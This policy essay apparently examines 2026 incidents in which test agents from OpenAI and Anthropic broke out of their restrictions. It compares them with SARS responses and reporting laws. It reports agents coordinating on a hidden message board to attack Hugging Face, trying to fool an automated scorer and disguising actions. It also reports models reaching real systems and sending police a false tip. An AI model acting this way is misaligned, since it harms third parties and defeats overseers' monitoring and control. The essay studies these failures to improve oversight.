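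Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had been trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

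Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the records it examined, though only on a small scale.

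The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI said its customers were unaffected (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. One OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. They fixed the problems they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents soon built a new message board. Toronto's hospitals made a similar mistake when they relaxed their SARS precautions too early.

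OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the system after learning what the agents had done.

### The limits of the investigation

METR's account is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set its scope. The investigators had seven questions to answer and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier signs and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR stated that nothing important was removed without a note saying so.

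Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out further problems with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. One reader noted that it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too favourably.

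Another reader wanted the law to require inquiries like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry had similar powers, but METR depends on companies to give it access.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

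The search missed a fourth case. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models believed they were in a simulation, as Anthropic had told them. But the company also found that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real.

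The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when testing one of Anthropic's models. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped.

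In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around limits on what it could read. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has since cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

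In the best-known case, on 18 July, a Claude model that was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. Officials criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

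The false tip did almost no harm, but it shows how the company and the people affected can both fail to notice an incident. An AI system's misbehaviour may leave only a record that nobody reads, whereas SARS patients eventually went to hospital, where a doctor could recognise the disease.

### Which reactions the incidents caused

Some official reactions clearly followed from the break-in. On 3 August the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. That day 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company in a letter to preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay written that week. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability.

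California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the break-in and sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices and US$2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, even 1,000 violations would cost a defendant only US$2.5 million.

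According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The companies also gave outsiders more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that after the break-in METR asked AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR, then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR and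 three other organisations. The incidents probably sped this up, since Anthropic's agreement with METR grew out of them, but both companies had worked with outside testers before.

The evidence is weaker for international diplomacy. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The timing is consistent with the incidents having prompted these steps, but the two governments had already held talks about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Taiwan's channel to Beijing produced almost no new information on the day the Wuhan outbreak became public, which is a reason to have modest expectations of the new channel.

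Congress had not passed any of the main proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the other two bills.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
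- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the Hugging Face case closely. But members of Congress had been proposing AI laws for years, and the bills address many other dangers.

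The US government was already becoming more willing to intervene in AI before the break-in, so that change cannot have been a response to it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

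### What companies must report

After SARS, Taiwan relied on doctors to report a dangerous disease quickly, even if they only suspected it. The two most relevant AI laws set a higher threshold for reporting and allow more time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines.

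| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's Communicable Disease Control Act | A suspected case of a Category 1 or 2 disease | Local health authority | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that injures or kills someone | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
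| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or disruption of essential services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so the clause on loss of control does not apply. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this clause applies, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The false tip to Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have to be reported.

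The EU law has a different gap. It does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. The law might still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

Two other arrangements resemble parts of Taiwan's system. SB 53 requires California to let the public report incidents, much as people in Taiwan could call the 1922 hotline. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the OECD's entry on Anthropic's break-ins, carries an "AI generated" label and a warning that it does not represent official views. The list is useful for research, but nobody at the OECD is responsible for acting on it.

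### Who could have stopped the agents

No American official seems to have had clear authority to halt OpenAI's tests in July. The export controls the Commerce Department used in June applied to models Anthropic had released, and it is uncertain whether they could cover an experiment inside an American company. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek fines but gives nobody the power to stop a model. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but that would not have helped with an internal test in the United States.

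OpenAI has since written rules on who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government could act nearly that fast. But the people making the decision work for a company that loses time and money whenever it pauses.

There is also no AI equivalent of Taiwan's Central Epidemic Command Center, whose commander can direct every ministry and local government. After the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face told law enforcement, Anthropic briefed the White House and individual agencies, and state attorneys general sent OpenAI letters and subpoenas. In Taiwan, all this information would have gone to one agency with a duty to act on it.

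Taiwan's reserve health workers train and drill every year, but drills for AI incidents are rare. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises with companies on AI security incidents in 2024, but neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires regular joint drills.

It is too early to expect a finished system. Taiwan opened its permanent command center in January 2005, about 18 months after its SARS epidemic ended. By early December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in. But Taiwan moved faster at the same stage, and within five months it had inspected its hospitals and begun to build the hospital network.

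### The incidents against the six conditions

The national histories of SARS, MERS and COVID-19 suggest six conditions under which an event prepares a state for a later one. Each of the two main AI cases meets at most a few of these conditions, even counting those it meets only partly.

| Condition | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's October report |
|---|---|---|
| Felt harm | Barely met. A company lost control of its servers and some data, but the public noticed no disruption. | Not met. Police software filtered out the false tip. |
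| Clear cause | Partly met. OpenAI found gaps in monitoring and several bad habits its models had learned, but outsiders could not test the main model. | Partly met. Anthropic blames a tendency to work around obstacles instead of stopping. |
| Resemblance | Mostly met for loss of control. The agents escaped restrictions, cooperated and disguised some actions. | Weakly met. The models showed a similar tendency in minor ways. |
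| An owner | Not met in government. Each company is responsible for its own repairs. | Not met in government. |
| Standing legal powers | Weakly met. California had to go to court, and Congress had passed no new law. | Weakly met. SB 53 probably did not require a report. |
| Repeated use | Partly met. Companies searched their records, but governments hold few drills. | Partly met. Anthropic publishes regular reports. |

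Harm, cause and resemblance are features of the event, but governments have to supply the owner, the legal powers and the practice. The low scores on those last three therefore partly reflect what officials have chosen not to do yet. After SARS, Taiwan's government also had to decide to build its command center.

### The case that the break-in is already formative

The strongest evidence is that OpenAI accepted delays in a race with its competitors, which is more convincing than a statement of concern. It paused a form of training for its newest models and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It also now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models in the kind of tests that led to the break-in.

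The incident also influenced companies other than the one that caused it. Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* mentions that Meta disclosed one on 6 August. AI companies checked their own systems within weeks, whereas when South Korea learned from MERS, Britain asked about the disease in an exercise and then dropped the subject.

Some people also saw the break-in as a disaster that almost happened, which is the more useful interpretation. Common Dreams quotes the policy researcher Theo Bearman calling it "a quintessential warning shot", and the company responsible used the same phrase. British officials did not react to SARS in a comparable way.

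Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident far more serious than any AI misbehaviour that companies had disclosed before. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes, from records she examined, how agents took risks with their own tasks to help the group and how some volunteered for experiments that might make them fail. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. Her forecast that they will probably be capable of this within six months is a guess.

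### The case that it is too mild or too easy to explain away

Many people could hear about the break-in and reasonably conclude that little had happened, since no hospital closed and nobody died. Understanding why it matters takes some knowledge of how companies test AI, whereas anyone could understand why sealing more than 1,000 people inside Hoping Hospital was frightening.

Some explanations make the incident sound less alarming. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had found a way to cheat at its task. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, switched off many safeguards, and set some tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks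 that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its public product's settings, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

These facts are good reasons to expect fewer break-ins by ordinary chatbots, but they are less reassuring about the next powerful model. An AI that cheats to reach its goal, as Woodward describes, is misaligned even if it has no malice. Companies will also keep testing new models before they know which safeguards those models need.

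An earlier attack is the best reason to doubt that harm alone decides which warnings people notice. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The attack affected far more people than the Hugging Face break-in but received much less attention. The essay suggests that the later break-in got more attention because it was a better story and because the AI companies themselves said it was important.

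Another possible reason is that a person directed the attack in Mexico, so officials could treat it as crime committed with a new tool, whereas no person directed the attack on Hugging Face. But if attention depends on what companies choose to announce, governments are learning about the danger from the firms they may need to restrain.

The companies' own reforms also have limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between one company slowing its own work for safety and the industry slowing down together, which it says needs coordination between government and industry. A company that pauses alone has to trust its competitors not to overtake it in the meantime.

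### What a more formative event would look like

An event that met more of the conditions would hurt people in daily life, have a cause that nobody could seriously dispute, and stop before the damage became permanent. For example, AI agents doing ordinary work for a company might shut down hospital computers in several countries for days before engineers regained control, and records might show that no person had told the agents to do it. The public would feel the harm, governments could not attribute it to unusual test conditions, and a treaty would be easier to negotiate because several countries had suffered.

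Nobody should hope for this. Patients would probably die, and nothing guarantees that the damage would stay small enough to be useful. Even SARS, which was easier to contain than COVID-19, came close to overwhelming the health systems that stopped it.

Evidence from future incidents may also be harder to interpret. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages, and they disguised their actions mainly to fool an automated scorer. Cotra points out that they could have tried to deceive human investigators instead, and she is not sure there will be another warning this clear. A more capable system might hide its part in a disaster, and governments would then learn the wrong lesson from it or none at all.

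Even a clear and painful event might not be enough, since Ontario's preparations lapsed after a deadly SARS epidemic. A government that waits for a worse AI incident would still need to name a responsible agency, give it powers and pay for drills afterwards, and it could do all of that now.

The reporting rules would be an easy place to begin. Taiwan's doctors report a suspected case of SARS without waiting for a death. A similar rule for AI would require a company to tell one named agency within 24 hours of suspecting that a model has escaped its restrictions, even if no one has been hurt. If OpenAI had been required to do this in late May, when one of its teams first saw agents reaching the internet, an outside agency could have started asking questions roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
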